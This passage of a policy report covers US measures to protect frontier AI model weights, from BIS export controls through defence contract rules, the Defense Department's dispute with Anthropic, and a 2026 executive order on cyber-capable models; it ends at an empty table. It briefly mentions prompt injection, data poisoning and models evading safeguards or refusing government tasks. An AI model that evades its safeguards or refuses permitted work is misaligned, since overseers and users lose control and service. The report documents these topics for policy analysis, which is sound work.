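The control also exempted closed models once an open model matched them. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free. The AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would identify the most capable open model and estimate how much computation it took to train an equally capable one. If they estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with less would no longer need a licence, and companies adapting open models could add as much as a quarter of that amount, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, without one.

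The threshold could therefore rise without a new regulation. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could loosen the American control for everyone by posting a very strong model. This was sensible up to a point, since requiring a licence for something freely available would only burden exporters.

The rule still produced some odd results. A developer would need a licence, and probably not get one, to send its weights privately to one company in Poland, yet BIS would not object if it posted the same weights where Chinese military researchers would find them. In practice, commercial interest prevented much of the problem, because a developer that has spent heavily on a model and sells access to it has little reason to give it away. But this meant BIS was relying on that interest to protect the most powerful models.

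### Models trained abroad on American technology

A developer might have avoided the control by training its model in another country. BIS prevented this with a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. It had already used this type of rule for chips.

BIS treated the data centre as a factory and the model weights as its product. If the data centre's important parts included advanced chips that were subject to the EAR, the weights were too. Most of the world's leading AI chips were subject to the EAR because companies design or manufacture them with American technology.

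A French company that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Lyon could give the weights to another French company under the licence exception, provided the recipient stored them securely. It would need permission from the Commerce Department to sell them to a Brazilian bank, and should expect a refusal. The model would still be subject to the rule even if the company fine-tuned it on chips with no American connection.

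Under BIS's 2009 letter, a US cloud provider that rented computing power to a foreign customer was not making an export. But when the American subsidiary of, say, an Indian company rented chips to train a model, the provider gave it the finished weights, and the subsidiary might send them to its parent. BIS told providers to treat such a customer as a red flag, its term for a sign of a possible export violation, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. A provider that ignored the red flag might share responsibility for a violation. BIS thus placed some duties on remote computing without treating the rental itself as an export.

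### Security as a condition of export

Companies could come under the security standards in two ways. Anyone using the licence exception for weights had to store them in a facility that met the standards on computer systems, AI and staff. An operator that wanted large numbers of chips for data centres abroad could apply to become a Validated End User, a status approved in advance by BIS that let exporters supply it without a separate licence each time. Validated End Users had to meet all the standards, including further conditions on ownership, suppliers and shipments.

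The chip limits gave operators a strong reason to apply. BIS scored chips by total processing performance, which is their peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers they work with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Most countries outside the favoured group could receive chips with a combined score of 790 million under ordinary licences through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single approved company could have about 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027, and those chips did not count against the country's limit.

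That second allowance was for a "national" Validated End User, a status that companies had to obtain separately for each country. A company from the United States or one of the listed partners could instead apply for "universal" status, which let it build almost anywhere. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced computing power within that group of countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States.

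BIS took most of the standards from other parts of the government:

| Subject | What the operator had to do | Where the standard came from |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | Protect weights and training secrets at the highest of three levels, with an outside assessor confirming it every year | A catalogue of controls from NIST, Commerce's standards agency, and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use |
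| Buildings | Have no windows around the servers, and use roving guards or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response | BIS, with parts of a Defense construction manual for rooms that hold secret intelligence |
| AI systems | Follow all the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, and keep records of use | The NSA, with related security goals from CISA |
| Staff | Vet people with access, and run a programme to detect disloyal insiders | BIS, with a CISA guide on insider threats |
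| Ownership (Validated End Users only) | Show that no embargoed country could control or influence the company | Defense's manual for contractors that handle classified information |

Operators had to meet the computer security standards for the most sensitive unclassified data that federal agencies keep in the cloud. BIS added nine more controls from the NIST catalogue, including a security operations centre and tests in which hired testers try to get into the building. Operators also needed hardware and software to detect tampering, and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

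The staff rules went further than ordinary employment checks. Operators were to reject anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, such as China, or for a company on the Entity List. Someone who had worked for another private company from an embargoed country might still be hired, but operators were to vet any remaining ties more closely.

Some BIS requirements applied specifically to weights. Operators had to store weights on machines that no other organisation used. They also had to limit the data rate of every connection through which someone might reach the weights to what they determined the connection needed. If someone could extract all the weights within six months at that rate, the connection could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning.

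The 400-billion-parameter model shows how strict this was. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 800 billion bytes. A thief could copy them in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, at only about 51,000 bytes per second. A home internet connection is much faster than that, and a busy chatbot service would also exceed that rate. Nearly every useful connection to the model would therefore need the narrow design, and an employee could not have an ordinary file-sharing link to the machine.

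Like the NSA and CISA, BIS could not order a company that exported nothing to follow this advice, but it could deny favourable export terms to companies that didn't follow it. An operator that broke its promises risked losing its approved status, chip allocation and future licences, as well as facing the usual penalties for breaking export law. BIS could also inspect its records and facilities. The NSA guidance was therefore compulsory for an operator in Singapore that wanted the benefits of the rule, though it remained voluntary for a developer in California.

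The main weakness of the arrangement was that a developer could protect the copy in Singapore to federal standards while keeping the original on a poorly defended server in Virginia. The standards also fell short of the highest security level in the RAND report.

The start date left another gap, because companies could have begun using the exception in May 2025, eight months before their facilities had to meet the standards on computer systems, AI and staff. A delay was hard to avoid, since operators needed time to rebuild server rooms and find accredited assessors, but the weights would have been just as easy to copy during that time as afterwards.

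### The dispute over the rule

Supporters argued mainly that the government had to control where the most advanced AI was built before adversaries obtained it through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pointed to reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in other countries. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, as saying the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries.

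BIS also wanted to gain time. It set the chip allowance for national Validated End Users about twelve months, or one generation of models, behind what it expected the most advanced training runs to need. That would give officials and developers a year to learn what each new generation could do, and to prepare defences, before the means to build it spread.

Opponents thought the system was large and complicated, and that it would hurt American companies and offend friendly governments. Nvidia was the most prominent AI company to speak out against it, according to Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks. A country that could not buy enough American chips might look for Chinese ones, and would then have less reason to cooperate with Washington on security.

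The list of favoured countries was hard to defend. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, although the EU is a single market, and it left out Poland, a NATO ally. BIS said it had chosen countries with measures against diversion and an environment in which companies would use AI to advance shared interests, but it did not publish a country-by-country comparison that would have shown excluded governments why they were left out.

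Most of these complaints concerned chips. The control on weights would have interfered with much less trade, since developers of the best closed models rarely gave copies to anyone. It would mainly have determined where those developers could store their models abroad and how well they had to protect them. The administration could have met the most serious objections to the rule by dropping the chip limits while keeping the security conditions for weights.

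### The May 2025 announcement

On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the entire rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as Kharon reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

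The announcement did not change the regulations because BIS had published no formal notice, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted. BIS promised a replacement but gave no date or details. It had already decided to abandon the rule when the comment period closed with 67 public comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). More than a year later, in June 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, still included the security conditions. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

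Until then, a developer that wanted to send weights abroad had to rely on an instruction to officials. The regulation still required a licence, and Kessler or a successor could have withdrawn the instruction without a rulemaking. A cautious lawyer might have advised keeping records, but companies had no practical reason to meet the security standards.

Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes three documents that BIS issued with the announcement: a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice to companies on how to keep chips from being diverted, and a warning about dealing in advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's. None of them replaced the control on weights, and in the policy statement BIS relied on its catch-all rules.

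According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025), companies had to examine their customers' activities more closely but could work on AI with many countries that the old rule would have restricted.

For the weights of a closed model above the threshold, the change looked like this:

| Transfer | Under the January rule | In practice after May 2025 |
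|---|---|---|
| An American developer stores weights on its own servers in Singapore | No licence if the facility meets the security standards | No licence and no required standard |
| It sells a copy to a Singaporean company | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence unless a catch-all rule applies |
| It sells a copy to a Chinese company | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence unless a catch-all rule applies |
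| A French company sells a copy of a model that it trained in France on American chips to a Brazilian bank | Licence, with a presumption of denial | American export law generally does not apply |
| A customer in China uses the model remotely | No new restriction | No new restriction |

Commerce still restricted the export of an advanced chip to China because someone might use it to train a powerful model, but had no general licence requirement for sending the finished model there. The catch-all rules offered real protection if the buyer had known military ties or was on the Entity List, but much less if the buyer looked like an ordinary business and the developer knew nothing to the contrary.

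Developers did not start selling their best weights to Chinese companies, because they had built their businesses on keeping those weights secret. The loss of the security requirements was more serious, because companies that stored weights abroad no longer had to meet an outside standard, and nothing replaced the annual assessment that would have shown whether they met it.

### The AI Action Plan

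On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* (2025) describes as placing a heavy emphasis on national security. The plan gave all three departments work on protecting AI but did not restore the control on model weights. It encouraged developers to release open models and treated American AI exports as a way to gain influence abroad.

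Commerce's main export-control task concerned the machines that make chips. Davis Polk's *America's AI Action Plan* explained that the department was to write new controls on the machines' components and sub-systems, because existing rules concentrated on complete systems. A Chinese manufacturer might otherwise buy the parts and assemble a machine that it could not import whole. Agencies were also to work with industry on technology that lets a chip's seller confirm which country the chip is in, which would make smuggling easier to detect. CAISI, Commerce's testing office, would work with other agencies to examine advanced models for national security risks.

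Homeland Security was given a task closer to protecting the models themselves. According to Woods Rogers' *Trump Administration Releases Action Plan and Executive Orders for “AI Dominance”*, the department was to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center with CAISI and the National Cyber Director, the President's senior adviser on cybersecurity. Such centres let companies in an industry warn one another about attacks, and this one would share AI-related warnings across critical infrastructure. The department had made this job harder in March by ending its arrangement for confidential talks with companies.

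Under the plan, Defense was to work with Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help leading developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders. Of the plan's measures, this was the closest to the security conditions that BIS had stopped enforcing two months earlier, and it depended on the developers' cooperation. Defense also had to help NIST and the intelligence agencies write new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Those centres were for military and intelligence work, so a developer that served only commercial customers could still choose its own level of protection.

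## From December 2025: security requirements in defence contracts

Five months after the AI Action Plan, Congress ordered the Department of Defense to make some of this protection compulsory for its AI suppliers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act that became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI that the department acquires. The department must then require its suppliers to follow them.

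The Defense Department can set security requirements without general power over private companies, because it can decline to buy from a supplier that rejects them. Unlike the January 2025 export rule, a contract can also protect model weights that never leave the country.

### What the framework must cover

Congress listed the risks that the framework has to address:

- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and their data
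- tampering by an adversary
- weaknesses in the supply chain, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data
- risks to and from the department's own workforce, including disloyal insiders

The item on insiders mentions only Defense's workforce. A developer's engineer who copies the weights is at least as dangerous, but Defense would have to address that risk under the heading of theft.

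The framework must become stricter as the harm from a stolen or altered system increases, and it must give priority to the most capable systems. For these, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons. The January 2025 rule required less because it based its computer standards on those for sensitive unclassified data. But Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and developers can use this to argue for weaker requirements.

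Defense must, as far as possible, build the framework on rules its contractors already know, particularly the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. At level 2, a contractor must meet 110 NIST requirements, including ones on controlling access to computers and handling security incidents. Level 3 adds 24 more for contractors that capable states are likely to target.

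CMMC protects government information that contractors hold, such as the drawings for a missile part. A developer's weights are usually its own property, so the developer could pass a CMMC assessment of the network that holds the department's documents without showing the assessor the machines that hold its model. Section 1513 fills this gap by expressly including weights, source code, training data and the details of training methods.

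### Deadlines

Defense must make the framework binding by amending its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, or by taking similar action. Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the amendment. It required only a progress update within 180 days (by June 16, 2026).

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department the same 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses itself. The policy must address attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) and model extraction (reconstructing a model from its answers). A report on how well existing practices worked was due on August 31, 2026, and had to identify any further legal powers the department needed. The report and the progress update go to congressional committees, and neither section requires Defense to publish them.

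The department kept buying AI in the meantime. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put advanced AI on its classified networks, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). New purchasing rules do not ordinarily change signed contracts, so the department would probably have to negotiate any later security terms into these agreements.

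### A company with two models

Suppose a developer sells one model to Defense and offers another only to the public. The developer is subject to section 1513 because it has an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. But its duties cover the model that Defense acquires and the components used to make and run it.

| What the developer holds | Does section 1513 apply? |
|---|---|
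| Weights of the Defense model, including the developer's own copy | Yes |
| Training code and methods used for both models | Yes, because the Defense model depends on them |
| Weights of the public model, trained separately | No |
| Weights of the public model, if the developer fine-tuned it to make the Defense model | Probably |
| A stronger model still in training | Not until Defense acquires it |

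It is uncertain whether the requirements cover a model that a developer fine-tuned to make a system for Defense. Congress included "all associated components" of an acquired system, and the original model seems to be one of them. But Congress also told Defense to tailor its requirements narrowly to the technology each company handles, and the developer could argue that this excludes a product Defense never ordered.

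The law has its greatest effect when Defense and the public use the same model. Congress did not distinguish between the copy delivered to the department and the one the public uses, so Defense could require the developer to guard both. This gives the developer a reason to sell Defense a separate or older model and keep its best one outside the rules.

The most serious gap concerns models still in training. A foreign intelligence service may want these most, and a thief could have months to copy one before Defense signs a contract.

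Defense has often obtained Anthropic's model Claude through other companies' platforms. A developer that supplies the department only this way may have no agreement with it, and Defense would then have to require the main contractor to pass the security terms on to the developer. A developer that sells nothing to Defense, directly or through others, has no duties under section 1513.

### The dispute with Anthropic

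As a customer, the Defense Department can also refuse to deal with a supplier. It did this to Anthropic in early 2026 because of a disagreement over how the military could use Claude.

Defense and Anthropic had worked together since 2024. Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn they began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Defense wanted permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

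Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Defense Department held that military decisions belong to the government and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful ones.

On February 24, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as indispensable.

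Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, explained the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Defense would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company, which might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations and that one of its leaders had questioned Claude's use in an operation already under way.

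Anthropic replied that it could not see, change or shut down a model once Defense was running it. Cloud providers and the department also tested each new version before putting it into use. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to the operation.

The government later stopped relying on the claim about live access and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. This is a real technical worry, because testers can't try every input and may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other company's.

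### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What Defense can do | Exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems | Bar contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the department's work |
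| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25, 2026 |

The California judge had suspended the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that section 3252 is directed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the judge found no sign that the department had considered any. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who holds a different post, had written the assessment instead, while negotiating with the company.

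The government did not defend the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute supported it. The judge also found that the government had denied the company a fair hearing and punished it for its public criticism. She left the Defense Department free to buy AI from other companies.

Less than a month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 act, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared" further restrictions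 on work it considered necessary, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The evidence about earlier refusals is weaker than it may appear. The California judge examined one, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested malice. The majority in Washington did not need to find malice, because it read the 2018 act as covering a supplier that openly designs its product to refuse certain work.

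The different statutory wording explains part of the disagreement, but the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. The California judge pointed to Michael's memo, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI for years without losing any defence work, and that Defense acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of his opinion.

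On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. It is hard to see why he would want one if he expected Anthropic to sabotage its software, so the email supports the California judge's view that the security rationale was a pretext. But it also fits Katsas's view that the real dispute was about a contract.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought the 2018 act did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026) similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had other threats in mind and that the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a risk. The association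 had backed Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable, since many software suppliers build limits into their products and restrict how customers may use them.

On September 3, a week after the California judgment, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under section 4713 was still in force, and the appeals court's later ruling allows Defense to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it for department work.

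On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Protecting the department from a supplier

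Defense could use section 4713 to help protect models. Because the act covers sabotage and data extraction by any person, the department could exclude a developer whose staff included foreign agents. Other developers might then guard their weights better to avoid losing defence business. They would have good reason to take the threat seriously, since Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures announced in February and March would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than its $200 million agreement with the department.

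But the Defense Department did not accuse Anthropic of guarding its weights badly. According to an account of the February 24 meeting that the government did not dispute, Hegseth did not say Claude was insecure or open to compromise. The designation did not require the company to move its weights, vet its employees or change anything else about its security.

In this case the designation protected the department from a supplier whose product might refuse tasks the department wanted done. That can be a legitimate reason to change suppliers, because an army has a serious problem if it discovers during an operation that its software will not perform a task, whatever the software company's motives. Defense could have addressed much of the problem by buying another model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government argued that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep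 Claude out of its contractors' work, but Michael had not given this reason in his memo.

Excluding a developer may also make its models harder to protect. Defense can impose security terms under section 1513 only on companies it has agreements with, so if it stops buying Claude, it can offer Anthropic only voluntary help.

The government continued to seek Anthropic's help in cybersecurity. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. The California judge cited news reports that the NSA had begun using it. She saw this as further evidence that officials did not really expect sabotage. Different officials may have disagreed, but a developer deciding how closely to cooperate with the government would have found their signals hard to interpret.

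### The October 2026 Senate bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed using contracts to learn more about developers' security. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the Defense Department 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, as Vincent reported. Four developers had received agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025.

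Banks said the reports would help the Pentagon "stop insider threats" while adversaries were trying to steal American technology. Gillibrand was more concerned about the department's own conduct and said it was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The reports would address both concerns by covering the developer's security and the behaviour of its models.

| What the company would report | When |
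|---|---|
| Security practices, and who has access to model weights and training | Under the new rules, with a certificate at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete |
| National security incidents, such as the theft of weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour in a model | Within seven days of discovering that the problem is material |

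Companies would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted autonomously without being prompted. Although a report of stolen weights would come too late to recover them, it could let Defense warn other developers and reconsider using a model that an adversary could now study for weaknesses.

Unlike the reporting system that Commerce proposed in 2024, the bill would not cover developers without a large defence contract, however powerful their models. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill includes a separate programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities to Defense.

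The senators' bill requires these reports, but its security guidance is voluntary. If a report showed that dozens of employees could copy a model's weights undetected, Defense would still need a contract term, such as those Congress ordered in section 1513, to make the company fix the problem.

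## Spring 2026: Homeland Security's role and the June 2 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The company reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Export licences and defence contracts can help keep an AI model away from an adversary, but the government now also had to consider what a model could do to other people's computers.

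Anthropic gave leading technology companies controlled access through Project Glasswing so that they could test their own products. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to security professionals in a similar way. But criminals were also using AI to look for flaws. Sandra Joyce told a House subcommittee on June 4 that Google had caught a criminal using an AI model to find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Google helped the maker fix it before the criminal could carry out a planned mass attack.

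A flaw remains dangerous until someone reports it to the maker, the maker writes a patch, and users install it. AI had sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, told the same hearing that developers had fixed only 6 per cent, or about 90, of the more than 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by May 22.

It was less clear how many more flaws each new model would find. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that it credited Mythos with finding, after an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported only one new flaw. Curl is far smaller than Firefox, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

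Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argued that nobody should have been surprised. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best models would score 87 per cent on a well-known software engineering test by early 2026. Mythos scored 93 per cent, only slightly higher. This is a fair criticism of how little the government had prepared, but steady progress can still cause a sudden problem once models can find flaws faster than people can repair them.

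### What Congress asked of Homeland Security

Congress turned to Homeland Security because CISA helps the owners of critical infrastructure defend their computers. In a May 7 letter, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin for a plan by July 1 to help state and local governments, which run or oversee many hospitals, water systems and schools (Senate Democrats, 2026). He cited researchers' estimates that models as capable as Mythos would be broadly available within six to twelve months.

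Schumer asked how the department would:

- assess the risks to infrastructure before then
- share news of AI-discovered flaws as it arrived
- get repairs to the right owners
- help them install patches quickly
- give them secure places to test their systems
- advise them on finding and training staff

He also objected that the department had suspended funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which had given state and local governments round-the-clock warnings and help with attacks.

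Schumer wanted Homeland Security to protect a small town's water system from a model like Mythos. None of his questions concerned the security of the AI developers, such as how to protect Mythos from a foreign intelligence service.

### CISA's staff and budget

CISA was poorly equipped to take on more work. Its staff fell 29 per cent, from 3,387 before Trump's inauguration to 2,389 by mid-December 2025, according to congressional hearing figures reported by CyberScoop. Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told lawmakers that CISA had enough staff. That is hard to reconcile with CISA's own finding that 40 per cent of positions in key mission areas were vacant, which retired rear admiral Montgomery (2026) cited in testimony to the House.

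The cuts were especially severe in the division that works with companies and other outside partners, which had lost as many as 95 per cent of its staff, according to press reports cited by Montgomery. An AI developer seeking CISA's advice would therefore have had fewer people to call, even if the agency's technical experts had stayed.

CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. One nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after a dispute about the Coast Guard held up his confirmation. In June, five of the agency's ten regional directors were acting, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Warner asked CISA whether it had studied the gaps left by the departures, and how many of its roughly 200 planned job offers were for the regions.

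Lawmakers had tried to stop the decline in January by directing CISA to maintain the workforce that its budget paid for, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). They gave CISA nearly $2.6 billion for fiscal 2026, almost $300 million less than the year before, according to SC Media's *House OKs Homeland Security spending legislation*. Senator Elissa Slotkin has put the cut at $385 million, according to Gooding's *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (2026). The House did not pass the department's funding until April 30, seven months into the fiscal year. By then, Trump had proposed cutting CISA by another $707 million in fiscal 2027.

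Mullin has since told House appropriators that CISA should hire about 600 people and that rebuilding it would probably take a year, according to The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee*.

In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, as CISA director. LoSapio promised senators an analysis of CISA's gaps but would not commit to a larger budget, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026). Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to place holds on his nomination after he denied that the Capitol came under attack on January 6, 2021. A hold signals that a senator will object to a quick vote. *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) suggests that a delay could seriously hurt LoSapio's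 chances because Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

### Should AI be critical infrastructure?

The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making AI the country's seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The sector would include model weights, the systems for testing models, data centres and AI chips.

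Supporters argue that many essential services increasingly depend on a few models, so an attack on one developer could disrupt banks, power companies and government offices at the same time. Adversaries have also shown that they will attack data centres. In March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon facilities in the Middle East, and one strike cut off transport, food delivery and financial services for millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

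Designation would give AI companies a stronger claim on the government's limited attention. They could get security software, help responding to attacks, advice on operating during an emergency, and current intelligence about threats, often for free. Even a wealthy developer could benefit, since it can't buy classified intelligence about foreign hackers.

However, the leading developers may not need a new sector to get this help, because they already fit under information technology, which CISA is responsible for. In July 2026 Homeland Security also introduced ANCHOR-CI to replace the confidential meetings it ended in 2025. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that the new system lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive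 the designation eventually, but warned that the 16 existing sectors vary greatly in how well they function.

Hayden also predicted that departments would fight over who should lead. Space companies have had this problem for years. CISA acknowledged in 2021 that space systems should be a sector, but the Biden administration did not make them one. Montgomery still wants a space sector led by NASA, with Defense and CISA keeping parts of the work. An AI sector would be at least as hard to assign, because Commerce and Treasury have taken larger roles in AI policy under Trump.

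The strongest practical objection to designation is that another sector would strain CISA's depleted staff. The agency already manages eight or nine sectors, depending on who is counting. Designation would also leave the main security problem unsolved, because a developer could still turn down CISA's help.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave CISA more work and divided responsibility for powerful models among several agencies.

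Section 1 sets out the government's policy of working with companies to strengthen computer systems, protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and develop the country's AI abilities.

Section 2 concerns the defence of computers. Most of its tasks had a deadline of July 2:

- Defense, and the interagency committee that sets security rules for national-security systems, had to give priority to protecting those systems and the department's own.
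- CISA had to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and expand the use of AI in cyber defence. It also had to help small operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate.
- Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software flaws.
- The White House budget office had to look for grant money for research on detecting flaws with AI.

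The government's personnel office had until August 1 to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

Under Section 3 of the order, Treasury, Defense through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA had until August 1 to design a classified test of a model's cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA's director and White House officials.

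The new threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas Commerce's 2025 threshold depended on the amount of computation used to train it. The new threshold can therefore cover a small model that is very good at hacking. It leaves out other dangers, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it also had strong cyber abilities.

The three departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that would receive it before the public did. The government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to those partners.

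Suppose a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public in November. The developer could let the government start testing on September 1, offer a shorter period, or offer none. The order would not require the developer to wait for the results. The 30 days are counted back from the release to the banks, so the government might have considerably longer before the public release.

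| Task | Who decides | Who designs or runs it | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
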